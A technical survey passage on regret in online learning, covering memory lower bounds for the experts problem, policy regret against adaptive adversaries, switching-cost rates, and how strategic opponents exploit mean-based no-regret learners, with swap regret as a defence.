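Srinivas, Woodruff and colleagues started this line of work with *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (2022). They proved that an average regret of δ per round requires on the order of N/(δ²T) bits of memory, even when each round's losses are drawn independently from the same distribution. Total regret of order √T, which Hedge achieves, therefore requires about N bits. But for a fixed δ the requirement falls as the game gets longer, so the bound does not rule out learners with little memory and somewhat higher regret.

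Finding even a roughly best action takes about N bits of memory, but Peng and Zhang showed that a learner with less memory can still have sublinear regret without knowing which action is best. Their learner divides the game into blocks and keeps a small pool of actions. At the start of each block, it adds a few random actions to the pool, then runs Hedge on the pool alone. At the end of the block, it drops an action if an older one in the pool has done at least as well, within a small tolerance, since the newer one joined.

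This works because, if the best action were added to the pool now, either an older member would eventually push it out or it would stay. In the first case, that older member does about as well and is already in the pool. In the second, the learner only has to sample the best action once, which takes about N random draws. The argument changes the learner's random draws while holding the losses fixed, so it fails against an adversary that reacts to the draws.

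With about √N memory, Peng and Zhang's algorithm has regret that grows like T^(4/5). *Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts* (Aamand, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lowered this to T^(2/3), and Peng and Rubinstein then came close to the best possible tradeoff between memory and regret. For large N and T, and memory S of at least a power of log(NT) and at most N, their algorithm's regret is about √(NT/S), up to logarithmic factors. They measure S in words of order log(NT) bits each. With a million actions, 1,000 words and a billion rounds, the formula gives a regret of a million, or 0.001 per round.

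Braverman, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model* that a learner with very little memory can achieve regret of about √(NT) even if it sees only the losses of its own action and one other action of its choice. They also assume an oblivious adversary.

### When the adversary sees past actions

An adversary that sees past actions can raise the loss of a good action as soon as the learner plays it. Peng and Rubinstein's lower bound builds on this idea. A simplified version has 10,000 actions in 100 groups of 100, and each group contains one hidden good action. The game runs in stretches of 10 rounds. Once the learner plays an action from a group, every action in that group has a loss of ½ in each remaining round of the stretch. In the other groups, the good actions have no loss and the rest have a loss of at least ½ on average.

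The learner can play actions from at most 10 groups in a stretch, so at least 90 good actions lose nothing. Averaged over the whole game, the best good action loses at most 0.05 per round. To compete with it, the learner must play a good action from a group it hasn't yet used in that stretch in nearly every round. It could do this by remembering ten good actions from different groups and playing each once per stretch. The square root comes from this count of ten, which is √N/10.

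A learner with less memory would have to find good actions again in every stretch. In each round, the losses in the untouched groups follow one of two fixed patterns, chosen by a coin flip, and the good actions are those with no loss in either pattern. A learner that has forgotten one pattern by the time it sees the other cannot tell which actions are good. Peng and Rubinstein make this precise using results on how many bits two people must exchange when each knows only one pattern.

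Their theorem covers any ε between (log N)⁴/√N and ½. A learner with memory well below √N/(ε(log N)³) cannot keep its regret at or below ε²T/20. They also give a learner with memory S whose regret in a long game is about √N × T/S, up to logarithmic factors. The reported threshold of about √N is therefore right, but only for very large N. With natural logarithms, no ε meets the theorem's condition unless N exceeds a trillion.

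Peng and Rubinstein describe √N memory as enough for regret that grows more slowly than T, which holds when memory grows faster than √N by a suitable factor. If N and the memory S stay fixed, with S well below N, the upper and lower bounds on regret are both proportional to T. With S = 100√N, the upper bound is about T/100 before logarithmic factors, however long the game lasts. Against an oblivious adversary, the same memory would give an average regret that shrinks to zero.

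The learner that achieves the upper bound samples some actions at random, tracks their losses for a while before playing them, and keeps those that clearly beat a fallback strategy. The fallback splits another random sample into groups and uses a different group in each round of a stretch. By the time the adversary sees an action, the learner has finished using that action's group for the stretch. An adversary that saw the mixed strategy p_t before choosing losses could penalise the group in the round when the learner uses it.

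### A hidden pair

A game with 100 actions and losses from 0 to 4 shows how a strong adaptive adversary can use p_t. The game is a small case of a construction by Peng and Zhang.

The adversary secretly picks two good actions, say 3 and 7, and keeps them for the whole game. In each round it looks at p_t and names whichever good action the learner is more likely to play. The learner loses 4 if it plays any of the other 98 actions, 1 if it plays the named action, and 0 if it plays the other good action.

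| Learner's mixed strategy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| ½ on action 3, ½ on action 7 | 0.5 |
| Action 3 with certainty | 1 |
| ½ on action 3, ½ on action 8 | 2.5 |
| 1/100 on every action | 3.93 |

A mixed strategy can have an expected loss below 1 against at most one hidden pair. For {3, 7} and {3, 8}, for instance, the two expected losses sum to at least 4 − 2p_t(3), which is at least 2. For two pairs with no action in common, they sum to at least 4.

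Suppose the learner has 10 bits of memory. It can be in 2^10 = 1,024 states, and its state determines its mixed strategy. There are 4,950 pairs, so for at least 3,926 of them every state has an expected loss of 1 or more. If the adversary picks the pair at random, the learner faces one of these pairs with probability at least 79%. The adversary names only one action per round, so one of the two good actions loses at most T/2 in total. For these pairs, the learner's regret is therefore at least T/2, no matter how it updates its memory.

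Thirteen bits are enough to give each of the 4,950 pairs its own state, so hiding a pair does not show that memory must grow in proportion to N. Showing that requires a larger hidden set.

### Larger hidden sets

Peng and Rubinstein make the size of the hidden set proportional to the learner's memory. If the learner has S bits of memory, with S below N/2000, the adversary hides a random set of 10S good actions. (Their paper gives the size as 100S in places, but its calculations use 10S.) In each round, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to every action outside the set and to the 2S good actions with the highest probabilities in p_t. The other 8S good actions have a loss of 0.

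1. The adversary penalises a fifth of the good actions in each round, so the best of them loses at most T/5.
2. To have an expected loss below 2/5, a mixed strategy must have more than 2S good actions among its 10S most likely actions.
3. A random hidden set puts fewer than S/20 good actions there on average. The chance of more than 2S is below (1/38)^S.
4. The learner has 2^S states. The share of hidden sets against which even one state does well is therefore below (2/38)^S, or (1/19)^S. With 10 bits, that is less than one in a trillion.

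So against nearly every hidden set, the learner loses at least 2/5 per round whatever state it is in, and its regret is at least T/5. Peng and Rubinstein also allow a state to produce a random mixed strategy, which weakens the loss bound to 3/10 per round and the regret bound to T/10.

The theorem states that sublinear regret against a strong adaptive adversary requires on the order of N units of memory. The proof counts 2^S states, so the units here are bits, although the paper elsewhere measures memory in words.

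*Streaming Algorithms for Learning with Experts* (Woodruff, Zhang and Zhou, 2023) describes Peng and Zhang's adversary as having access to the learner's internal state. The proofs require only a weaker adversary, which sees p_t but not the memory that produced it and doesn't have to know the learner's algorithm.

### The link to zero-sum games

Peng and Zhang's earlier proof treats the problem as a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains whatever the learner loses. Their game extends the hidden pair to a hidden set of K good actions. The learner's best strategy is to give each of them probability 1/K, so its expected loss is 1/K whichever good action the adversary names. The adversary can guarantee the same expected loss by naming good actions at random, so the value of the game is 1/K.

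A learner with low regret must come close to this value even if it doesn't know the set at the start. The adversary names one good action in each of T rounds, so at least one good action has a total loss of at most T/K. If the learner's regret is at most εT, its average loss is at most 1/K + ε, so in at least one round its mixed strategy must be nearly optimal for the hidden set. The learner therefore needs, for every set the adversary might have chosen, a memory state that produces such a strategy.

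Here the adversary uses its view of p_t to always name the good action that the learner is most likely to play. The learner's loss then reveals how far p_t is from optimal. An adversary that had to guess p_t could miss the learner's weak point.

With K = 1/(2ε), Peng and Zhang show that each state does well against only a tiny share of the hidden sets. They conclude that, for large N and T and any ε below 1/40, a learner needs on the order of min(log₂ N/ε, N) bits of memory to achieve regret of order εT. For a fixed ε, this bound is much weaker than Peng and Rubinstein's later result. With a billion actions and ε = 0.01, it gives about 3,000 bits, ignoring the constant factor, while Peng and Rubinstein's proof applies to any learner with fewer than 500,000 bits. Peng and Zhang's bound reaches the order of N only when ε is tiny, as it is for regret of T^0.99 in an extremely long game.

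### Why Hedge escapes

Hedge has enough memory to distinguish every hidden set. In the game with 100 actions, each bad action's total loss rises by 4 per round, while the totals of the two good actions together rise by 1. Hedge soon puts almost all its probability on the good pair and splits it nearly evenly. Over 10,000 rounds each total is at most 40,000 and fits in 16 bits, so Hedge needs 1,600 bits. In general it needs on the order of N log T bits. The lower bound is of order N, so another learner could reduce this by at most a factor of order log T.

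Learners with little memory have to randomise what they remember as well as what they play. If a fixed rule updated the memory, an adversary that knew the rule could write out all its losses before the game, as it can against Hedge. The requirement of N/2000 bits would then apply against an oblivious adversary too. Sampling the pool at random avoids this.

Woodruff and colleagues studied a case where the learner does not need randomness. The learner makes yes-or-no predictions, and the best of N predictors makes only M mistakes in T rounds. They prove that a deterministic learner with an average regret of r needs on the order of NM/(rT) bits of memory. If the best predictor makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds and r is 0.05, this is N/5 bits, ignoring constant factors.

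Woodruff and colleagues also give a randomised learner for use against an adversary that sees past predictions. It runs about √T copies of a low-memory algorithm and predicts with a noisy median of their answers, which reveals little about any one copy's pool. It works only if the best predictor makes few mistakes. Peng and Rubinstein note that the method does not carry over to a learner that must reveal its action, since a choice among many actions is much harder to disguise than a yes-or-no prediction.

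These results all concern the worst case and measure memory in bits, so they do not by themselves explain high regret in a language model that sees only a summary of its history. With two actions, 25 rounds and whole-number losses up to 10, each action's total loss is at most 250, so both totals fit in 16 bits. A summary listing them would contain all the history Hedge uses. If a model still had high regret with such a summary, the cause would be how it used the totals.

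## An adversary that copies EXP3, and the measure called policy regret

Arora and colleagues proposed policy regret because ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the adversary reacts to the learner. In that case, it describes what they call a "peculiar situation", in which the adversary responds to the learner's moves while the learner secretly plays something else.

A learner can keep its regret low by making the alternatives worse. Suppose that whenever the learner plays action 3, the adversary gives every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that always plays action 3 loses 1 in every round after the first, but the recorded loss of every other action in those rounds is also 1. The learner's regret therefore never exceeds 1, although it might have lost almost nothing by avoiding action 3.

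Policy regret charges each alternative what it would really have cost. Let f_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the loss in round t after the learner has played actions a_1 to a_t. Together, the functions f_1 to f_T contain the adversary's response to every possible history. With E for the average over the learner's random draws, the two measures are:

Ordinary regret = Σ_t E[f_t(a_1, …, a_t)] − min_y Σ_t E[f_t(a_1, …, a_(t−1), y)]

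Policy regret = Σ_t E[f_t(a_1, …, a_t)] − min_y Σ_t f_t(y, …, y)

Against an oblivious adversary the two are equal, because f_t then depends only on the current action.

### Punishing the first move forever

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary.

1. Pick an action y that the learner plays in round 1 with some probability p above zero.
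2. In round 1 every action has a loss of 0. From round 2 on, every action has a loss of 1 if the learner's first move was y, and 0 if it was anything else.
3. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1).
4. A player that used any other action throughout would have lost nothing, so the learner's policy regret is at least p(T − 1).

The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in every round.

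If the learner starts with equal probabilities, this adversary forces a policy regret of only about T/N. A modified adversary can force more by picking the action that the learner is least likely to play first and punishing every other first move. The learner then avoids punishment with probability at most 1/N, so its policy regret is at least (1 − 1/N)(T − 1). This is close to the ordinary regret of T(1 − 1/N) that an action-seeing adversary can force, but the modified adversary only has to remember one past action.

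More memory, computing power or feedback would not help the learner, because its first move decides everything and it has learned nothing by then.

### The adversary that copies EXP3

The second adversary in Arora and colleagues' paper simulates EXP3, the bandit counterpart of Hedge, and sets the loss of each action equal to EXP3's current probability of playing it. They state without proof that EXP3 then moves towards playing all actions with equal probability and loses a constant amount per round, while playing any single action throughout would have lost little.

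The EXP3 formula shows why. When EXP3 draws action i, it observes a loss of p_t(i) and divides it by p_t(i), so the estimate is always exactly 1. EXP3's estimated total for an action is therefore just the number of times it has drawn that action, n_t(i):

p_t(i) = exp(−η n_t(i)) / Σ_j exp(−η n_t(j))

Each draw makes the drawn action a little less likely next time, so the counts stay close together and the probabilities stay near 1/N, especially when η is small. The expected loss in each round is Σ_i p_t(i)², which is at least 1/N.

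If a player always chose action 1 instead of following EXP3, the adversary would still simulate EXP3 on that player's history. With two actions, the simulated probability of action 1, and so its loss, would be 1/(1 + exp(ηk)) after k rounds, which falls quickly towards zero.

The table shows approximate figures for 10,000 rounds, two actions and a standard learning rate of 0.0083.

| Quantity | Value |
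|---|---|
| EXP3's expected loss | 5,010 |
| Loss of either action on the recorded losses | 5,000 |
| Loss of either action if played throughout | 84 |
| Ordinary regret | 10 |
| Policy regret | 4,926 |

EXP3 does almost as well as possible by the usual measure of regret, but it loses about 60 times as much as a player that never learns when judged by policy regret.

These figures depend on what the adversary would have done in games that nobody played. A strong adaptive adversary could instead read the learner's real probabilities and set each action's loss equal to its probability. Against EXP3, it would choose the same losses as the adversary that simulates EXP3. But a player that put all its probability on action 1 would now lose 1 in every round, or 10,000 in total. EXP3's policy regret against single actions would therefore be about −4,990 instead of 4,926. The record of a game is enough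 to calculate ordinary regret, but calculating policy regret also requires the adversary's rule.

### The favourite-penalising rule

The favourite-penalising rule puts a loss of 10 on the more likely of two actions, whatever the learner has done before, so the adversary's response to every alternative is known. Arora and colleagues define policy regret for adversaries that react to actions, but the definition extends naturally to one that reacts to probabilities. The calculations below are original to this report.

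A player that always puts probability 1 on the same action loses 10 in every round, while one that always answers (0.5, 0.5) loses 5, the least possible. Policy regret therefore depends on whether the alternatives include mixed strategies:

- Against the best single action, it is the learner's expected loss minus 10T. This is never positive.
- Against the best constant mixture, it is the learner's expected loss minus 5T, which equals 10 × (sum of margins).

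The comparison with mixtures is more useful because it measures how much loss the learner could have avoided. Here are the four learners that earlier faced the rule for 25 rounds.

| Learner | Expected loss | Ordinary regret | Policy regret, best single action | Policy regret, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-the-leader | 250 | 130 | 0 | 125 |
| Puts 0.8 on the current leader | 200 | 80 | −50 | 75 |
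| Hedge, standard step size | 139 | 19 | −111 | 14 |
| Always (0.5, 0.5) | 125 | 125 | −125 | 0 |

Follow-the-leader and the learner that never moves have nearly the same ordinary regret, but follow-the-leader incurs 125 in avoidable loss. The learner that never moves incurs none, even though its ordinary regret grows as 5T when ties go to action 1.

Under this rule, ordinary regret equals policy regret against mixtures plus 5 × |n_1 − n_2|, the term for unevenly spread penalties. Since that term is never negative, a learner with sublinear ordinary regret, such as Hedge with a suitable step size, also has sublinear policy regret against mixtures. High ordinary regret does not imply high policy regret, because it may come from the uneven penalties.

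This matters for GPT-4 because Park and colleagues could not rule out linear regret under the rule. If ordinary regret were 100 over 25 rounds, for instance, the avoidable loss could be anywhere from 5 to 95. That regret also does not mean that GPT-4 passed over a better action. The action used to calculate regret has a recorded loss of at most 120, but playing it in every round would have led to a loss of 250.

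GPT-4's waste could be calculated from its total expected loss, because everything above 5 per round was avoidable. A large excess would be a failure, and ignorance of the rule would be a weak excuse, since Hedge does not know the rule either and wastes only 14.

Someone who did not know the rule might still criticise the learner that never moves, because it sees action 1 lose 10 and action 2 lose 0, 25 times in a row. If those losses had been fixed in advance, staying at (0.5, 0.5) would have been a serious mistake, and the learner could only have found this out by shifting towards action 2. Its loss is the lowest possible because of how this adversary reacts, so the result is little evidence of good judgement.

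### Playing in blocks

A learner can keep policy regret sublinear if the adversary has bounded memory. An adversary has memory m if its loss in each round depends only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it. An oblivious adversary has memory 0. A charge for changing actions, such as a trading fee, needs memory 1.

Neither of the first two adversaries in this section qualifies, because one remembers the first move forever and the other needs to know how often the learner has drawn each action.

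Arora and colleagues handle an adversary with memory m by dividing the game into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. EXP3 draws one action per block, plays it in every round of the block, and updates once on the block's average loss. The proof compares this learner with one that always plays action y.

1. For EXP3, each block is like one round of an ordinary game. If R(J) bounds its ordinary regret over J rounds, its regret over the T/τ blocks is at most τR(T/τ) in the original losses.
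2. This ordinary comparison switches to y at the start of a block. In the first m rounds, the adversary still remembers actions from the previous block, so the losses may differ from those of a player that had always used y. The difference is at most 1 per round.
3. After those m rounds the adversary remembers only y, so the losses are the same.
4. Over all the blocks, the difference adds up to at most mT/τ. Any rounds left over at the end add at most τ.

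Policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

Longer blocks give EXP3 fewer chances to learn, but shorter blocks leave a larger share of rounds affected by earlier actions. With EXP3's bound of √(7JN ln N) for J blocks and N actions, the best block length over T rounds is of order T^(1/3), which gives a bound on policy regret of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, two actions and a memory of 1, the blocks last about 47 rounds and the policy regret bound is about 43,000, or 0.043 per round.

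The learner does not need to know m, as long as its blocks are longer than m. If it knows m, it can ignore the losses from the first m rounds of each block. The remaining losses do not depend on earlier blocks, so the underlying algorithm needs a guarantee only against oblivious adversaries. The method also works under full-information feedback, since the learner can ignore the extra losses it sees.

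### Why the rate cannot be better

Arora and colleagues did not know whether another method could improve on T^(2/3). Later work showed that no method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors for bandits with switching costs. *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2014) reviews the proof.

The adversary makes the loss of one of two actions lower by a constant gap of about T^(−1/3), and adds the same random fluctuation to both losses in each round. Because the fluctuation is much larger than the gap and the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose, the learner can compare the actions only by switching between them, and each switch adds 1 to its loss.

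With a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap is 0.01. The learner needs about 10,000 switches to identify the better action, which adds about 10,000 to its regret. If it switches much less often, it cannot tell the actions apart, and playing the worse one half the time adds about 5,000.

If the fluctuation were independent in every round, the learner could average each action's losses over a long stretch and find the gap with a single switch. A random walk, which adds noise to the previous round's value, would prevent this but would soon leave the range from 0 to 1. The construction instead adds noise to the value of an earlier round, found by writing the round number in binary and changing its last 1 to 0. Round 13 (1101) builds on round 12 (1100), and round 12 builds on round 8 (1000). Even after a million rounds, each value is the sum of at most about 20 random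 steps.

Dekel and colleagues found the same T^(2/3) rate for bandits when the loss is the larger of the current and previous actions' values, so that a bad choice raises the loss in two rounds. The rate also holds when the loss is the smaller of the two, so that a good choice keeps the next round's loss low as well. If the loss is a fixed weighted sum of the two values, the rate improves to √T.

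Full-information feedback brings the rate for switching costs down to √T, but it does not do so for every adversary with memory 1. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, prove this with an adversary that delays its losses by a round:

f_t(a_(t−1), a_t) = L_(t−1)(a_(t−1)) + (1 if a_t differs from a_(t−1))

Under full information, the learner sees the loss each current action would have incurred after its actual previous action. But the unknown part, L_(t−1)(a_(t−1)), is the same in all of these losses, so the learner still finds out only about the action it played, as in a bandit game.

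Their explicit lower bound is T^(2/3)/(500 log₂ T). This is only about 1 for a million rounds, and it exceeds √T only after about 10^28 rounds. The result therefore establishes the rate for very long games but gives little information about the regret in games of practical length.

Dekel and colleagues note that the rate against any adversary with a fixed memory m would return to √T if the learner could also see the loss each action would have incurred after every possible history. The rate is slower because the learner doesn't know how the adversary would have reacted to other past actions.

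### Learning the adversary's reaction rule

A learner can also achieve √T regret if the adversary's reactions follow a fixed, learnable rule. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies games played in episodes of several steps. Both players' actions change a hidden state, and each player sees only signals about it. A policy here is a rule for acting throughout an episode. The adversary chooses its policy as a fixed function of the learner's last m policies. These include the current one, so the adversary has information similar to that of a strong adaptive adversary.

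The learner keeps a set of models of the game and the adversary that fit the data so far. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks the policy with the highest value under the most favourable model in the set.
2. It plays that policy for m − 1 episodes and discards the data, which gives the adversary time to forget the earlier policies.
3. It keeps playing the policy for up to 2, 4, 8 and so on episodes, doubling the limit each time, but stops as soon as the data contradict the chosen model.
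4. It adds the new data and updates the set.

Like the blocks above, this limits how often the learner changes policy. The early stop is essential because without it the learner can commit to a bad policy for so long that its expected policy regret is at least T/4, as Arora shows.

The algorithm's policy regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the complexity of the game. No method can improve the dependence on T, because even a game with a memoryless adversary can contain an ordinary bandit problem. The T^(2/3) lower bounds do not apply here because they rely on losses that fluctuate over time, while this game and the adversary's reaction rule stay the same, so old data remain useful.

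Arora's guarantee also requires the adversary's response to change smoothly with the learner's policy. This rules out an adversary that treats one exact policy well and all similar ones badly. It also rules out the favourite-penalising rule, since moving from (0.501, 0.499) to (0.499, 0.501) shifts the whole loss to the other action. Arora cites a counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang in which the adversary has bounded memory and a fixed rule, but sublinear policy regret is impossible without such a condition. The algorithm is also hard to run, because finding the best policy in such games can be intractable even when the learner knows the rules.

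### Opponents in repeated games

Arora and colleagues first defined policy regret by comparing the learner with constant actions, but in many repeated games a good player has to respond to the other side. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines Repeated Policy Regret, or RP-Regret, which compares the learner with an alternative strategy that reacts to the history and may change over time. In this comparison, the opponents keep their strategies but respond to the alternative strategy's actions.

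Their main example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Higher payoffs are better, and the table gives the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Defect | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Suppose both players use tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. They cooperate throughout, and each earns 15 over 25 rounds. Against the opponent's recorded moves, constant defection would have earned 25, so each player has an ordinary regret of 10, or 0.4T over T rounds. But the opponent would have responded by defecting from the second round on, so constant defection would have earned 1.0 once and 0.2 in each of the other 24 rounds, for a total of 5.8.

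The best alternative is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns an extra 0.4. RP-Regret is therefore at most 0.4, however long the game lasts. If both players instead keep their ordinary regret sublinear, they must end up defecting nearly all the time, and each earns an average payoff of about 0.2.

RP-Regret can still be impossible to keep low. In one proof by Liu and colleagues, a player guesses which side of a coin an opponent will show. The opponent always shows the side that the player is less likely to guess, which is the favourite-penalising rule with a loss of 1. The player loses at least 0.5 per round. The alternative strategy guesses every coin correctly and loses nothing, so RP-Regret is at least T/2 over T rounds.

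This is consistent with the earlier finding that nobody can lose less than half the penalty to the rule, because opponents in Liu and colleagues' model react only to past actions. The calculation therefore treats the coin sides as a fixed list, which the alternative can exploit. If the opponent had kept reacting to the alternative's probabilities, the alternative would also have lost at least 0.5 per round.

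Liu and colleagues exclude such alternatives by limiting how much the alternative strategy may change over time. They also have to limit its memory, because an unchanging strategy that can count the rounds could contain the same list of guesses.

The opponent's memory must also be limited, and limiting how many rounds it looks back is not enough. In another proof, the opponent bases its second move on the player's first move and then repeats its own previous move in every later round. It never looks back more than one round, but it has unlimited memory in Arora and colleagues' terms because every later loss depends on the player's first action.

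Liu and colleagues instead require the influence of older moves to fade exponentially. They show that a learner can then achieve sublinear RP-Regret, provided that the alternative strategy is limited and the learner can solve a hard optimisation problem. They also give a more practical algorithm for opponents that change their strategies slowly.

A third algorithm minimises a simpler version of policy regret, which compares the learner's strategy with alternatives that differ from it in only one round at a time. Liu and colleagues tested it in Stag Hunt, a game where two players each earn 1.0 if both hunt stag and 0.5 if both hunt hare. In either case, neither player gains by switching alone. Over 10,000 simulated runs with random starting strategies, two players using the algorithm reached the stag outcome more often than the hare outcome.

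## Opponents that exploit low-regret learners for their own gain

The adversaries so far have wanted the learner to do badly. A seller or a rival firm usually wants a high payoff for itself and doesn't care about the learner's regret. It can take a lot from a learner whose regret stays low, possibly without seeing the learner's probabilities. Because both sides can now gain, the figures below are payoffs, and higher is better.

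### Mean-based learners

A mean-based learner nearly always plays an action whose average past payoff is at or near the best. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term. Over T rounds, an algorithm is γ-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff so far trails another's by more than γT. It is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Common versions of Hedge, FTPL and EXP3 are mean-based.

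Hedge is mean-based because it gives an action that trails another by D in total payoff a probability of at most exp(−ηD), where η is the step size. In a game of 10,000 rounds with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard step size is about 0.0235, so an action that trails by 200 has a probability below 0.01. Hedge is therefore 0.02-mean-based in that game.

Being mean-based is different from having low regret. Follow-the-leader, for example, is mean-based but has linear regret on the alternating sequence. *Mean-based algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) shows that an algorithm can have both properties even under bandit feedback, although γ then cannot shrink faster than about 1/√t after t rounds.

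An opponent can exploit mean-based learners because they choose actions by total past payoff, which counts the first round as much as the latest one. They are therefore slow to react when an action with a good early record turns bad or one with a bad early record turns good.

### A game in two halves

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a game in which the opponent chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

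| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The 0.1 stands in for a small payoff that shrinks as the game gets longer in the original.

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, for a payoff of 2. But the learner's best reply to Bottom is Middle, so if the opponent played Bottom from the start, the learner would soon settle on Middle and the opponent would lose 2 per round.

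Suppose the opponent instead plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. The next table shows a learner that starts with Left and then always plays the action with the highest total.

| Rounds | Opponent plays | Learner plays | Totals for Left, Middle, Right at the end | Opponent earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Top | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 | −500 |
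| 5,501–10,000 | Bottom | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 | 0 |

The opponent loses nothing in the first half, and Middle ends it 5,000 behind Right. Middle then earns 1 per round in the second half, so it needs all 5,000 rounds to catch up. Meanwhile, the learner uses up its gains on Left and moves to Right, where the opponent wants it.

The learner earns 0 in total, and no single action would have earned more, so its regret is zero. Hedge resists the plan only slightly better. With its standard step size for this game, the opponent earns about 7,850, while Hedge's regret is about 28, well below its guaranteed maximum of 148.

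The opponent here is oblivious, so the learner's policy regret is just as low. The opponent must know the payoffs and that the learner is mean-based, but it does not need to see p_t or know the exact algorithm.

### A price that starts at zero

Braverman and colleagues studied the same weakness in a repeated sale. In each round, a seller offers one item to a buyer who values it at ¼ with probability ½, at ½ with probability ¼, and at 1 with probability ¼. The buyer runs a separate mean-based algorithm for each value. Over 1,200 rounds, the best fixed price earns the seller 300.

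The seller can earn more by giving the item away for 600 rounds and then charging 1:

- When its value is 1, the buyer never pays more than the item is worth, so it buys throughout.
- When its value is ½, it gains ½ per purchase in the free rounds and loses ½ per purchase afterwards. Buying has a positive total until the very end, so it buys throughout.
- When its value is ¼, it gains ¼ per purchase and then loses ¾. The total reaches zero around round 800, and it stops.

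The seller therefore earns 200 from rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 from the last 400 rounds, when the buyer buys half the time, for a total of 400. In the second half, a buyer with a value of ½ pays twice what the item is worth, but over the whole game it breaks even. Never buying would also have given it a net gain of zero, so it has no regret.

The seller can take nearly the full value of the items, 600 here, by offering more bids with carefully timed prices. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to several mean-based buyers. *Prior-Free Dynamic Auctions with Low Regret Buyers* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that the result also nearly holds when an adversary picks the buyer's values.

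Refusing to bid above one's value only partly protects a buyer. Suppose that a bid of ½ always wins, a bid of ¼ wins only after round 400, and winners pay their bids. A buyer with a value of 1 would do better by switching to ¼ after round 400. But ¼ would have earned nothing up to then, and its total catches up with ½'s only in the last round, so the buyer keeps bidding ½. The seller earns 350.

The buyer's behaviour looks foolish only to someone who knows the price schedule. Braverman and colleagues point out that a buyer who sees the price jump cannot tell whether the increase is permanent or temporary.

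### The Stackelberg value

The usual benchmark for the opponent's gains is the Stackelberg value, V. It is the most the opponent could earn per round by announcing a mixed strategy in advance if the learner plays a best response to it and breaks ties in the opponent's favor.

In the game with three columns, the Stackelberg value V is 0. If the opponent commits to Bottom with probability above ½, the learner's best response is Middle and the opponent gets −2. If the opponent commits to Bottom with probability ½ or less, no column gives the opponent more than 0. So all of the 9,000 the opponent earned over 10,000 rounds was above the Stackelberg value.

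Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can get close to V per round against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. The opponent slightly adjusts the strategy it commits to so that the reply it wants becomes strictly the best for the learner. Every other reply then adds at least a fixed amount to the learner's regret, so a learner with sublinear regret can choose those replies in only a vanishing share of rounds.

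This requires the opponent to know the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that knowing only that the payoffs are one of two possible tables is not always enough. For some pairs of tables, every strategy the opponent could use falls short of V by an amount proportional to T against some no-regret learner in one of the two games.

### Why low swap regret protects the learner

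An opponent cannot earn more than VT plus a sublinear amount if the learner has sublinear swap regret. The proof by Deng and colleagues sorts the rounds by the learner's action:

1. For each action b, take the opponent's average play over the rounds in which the learner played b. This average is a mixed strategy.
2. If b is not a best response to that mixed strategy, the learner could have gained by replacing b with a better reply in all those rounds. Low swap regret means that such rounds make up a vanishing share of the game.
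3. In the remaining rounds, b is a best response to the opponent's average play. The opponent could have announced that average as a commitment, so it earns at most V per round there.

The exploitation doesn't show up in ordinary regret, which is calculated for each action over the whole game, so Middle's losses in the first half cancel its gains in the second. Swap regret is calculated separately over the rounds in which the learner played Right. Replacing Right with Middle in those rounds would have earned the learner 4,500. Hedge's swap regret in this game is about 4,050, while its ordinary regret is 28.

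Braverman and colleagues give a similar defence for buyers, an algorithm that also keeps the buyer's regret low compared with acting as if its value were lower. In the example, the buyer with a value of ½ would then copy the buyer with a value of ¼, who stopped at round 800. Against this algorithm the seller earns at most the revenue of the best fixed price plus a sublinear amount, even if it sees the buyer's probabilities before setting each round's prices. Games with private information generally need this kind of extra condition, and Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) introduced a stronger measure for them called polytope swap regret.

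Ordinary low regret is enough to prevent this exploitation in two special cases. The first is when the learner has only two actions. The gain from exchanging them is then the sum of the gains from switching to each one throughout, so sublinear ordinary regret implies sublinear swap regret. The second is a constant-sum game, where the learner loses whatever the opponent gains.

A cap on the opponent's earnings does not determine how well the learner does. In the three-column game, an opponent that always played Top would have earned its Stackelberg value of 0 and left the learner with 1,000, which the exploited learner did not get. But Durmann and Kleber note that in repeated contracts and price competition, both sides may benefit when one plays strategically against a mean-based learner. Braverman and colleagues left open whether a buyer could ever be better off with an exploitable algorithm.

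### How hard is it to plan the exploitation?

The two-halves plan is easy to find by hand, but planning can be very hard in larger games. Deng and colleagues describe the opponent's task as steering the learner's totals, which change with each move and determine what the learner plays next. They left open how to compute the best path.

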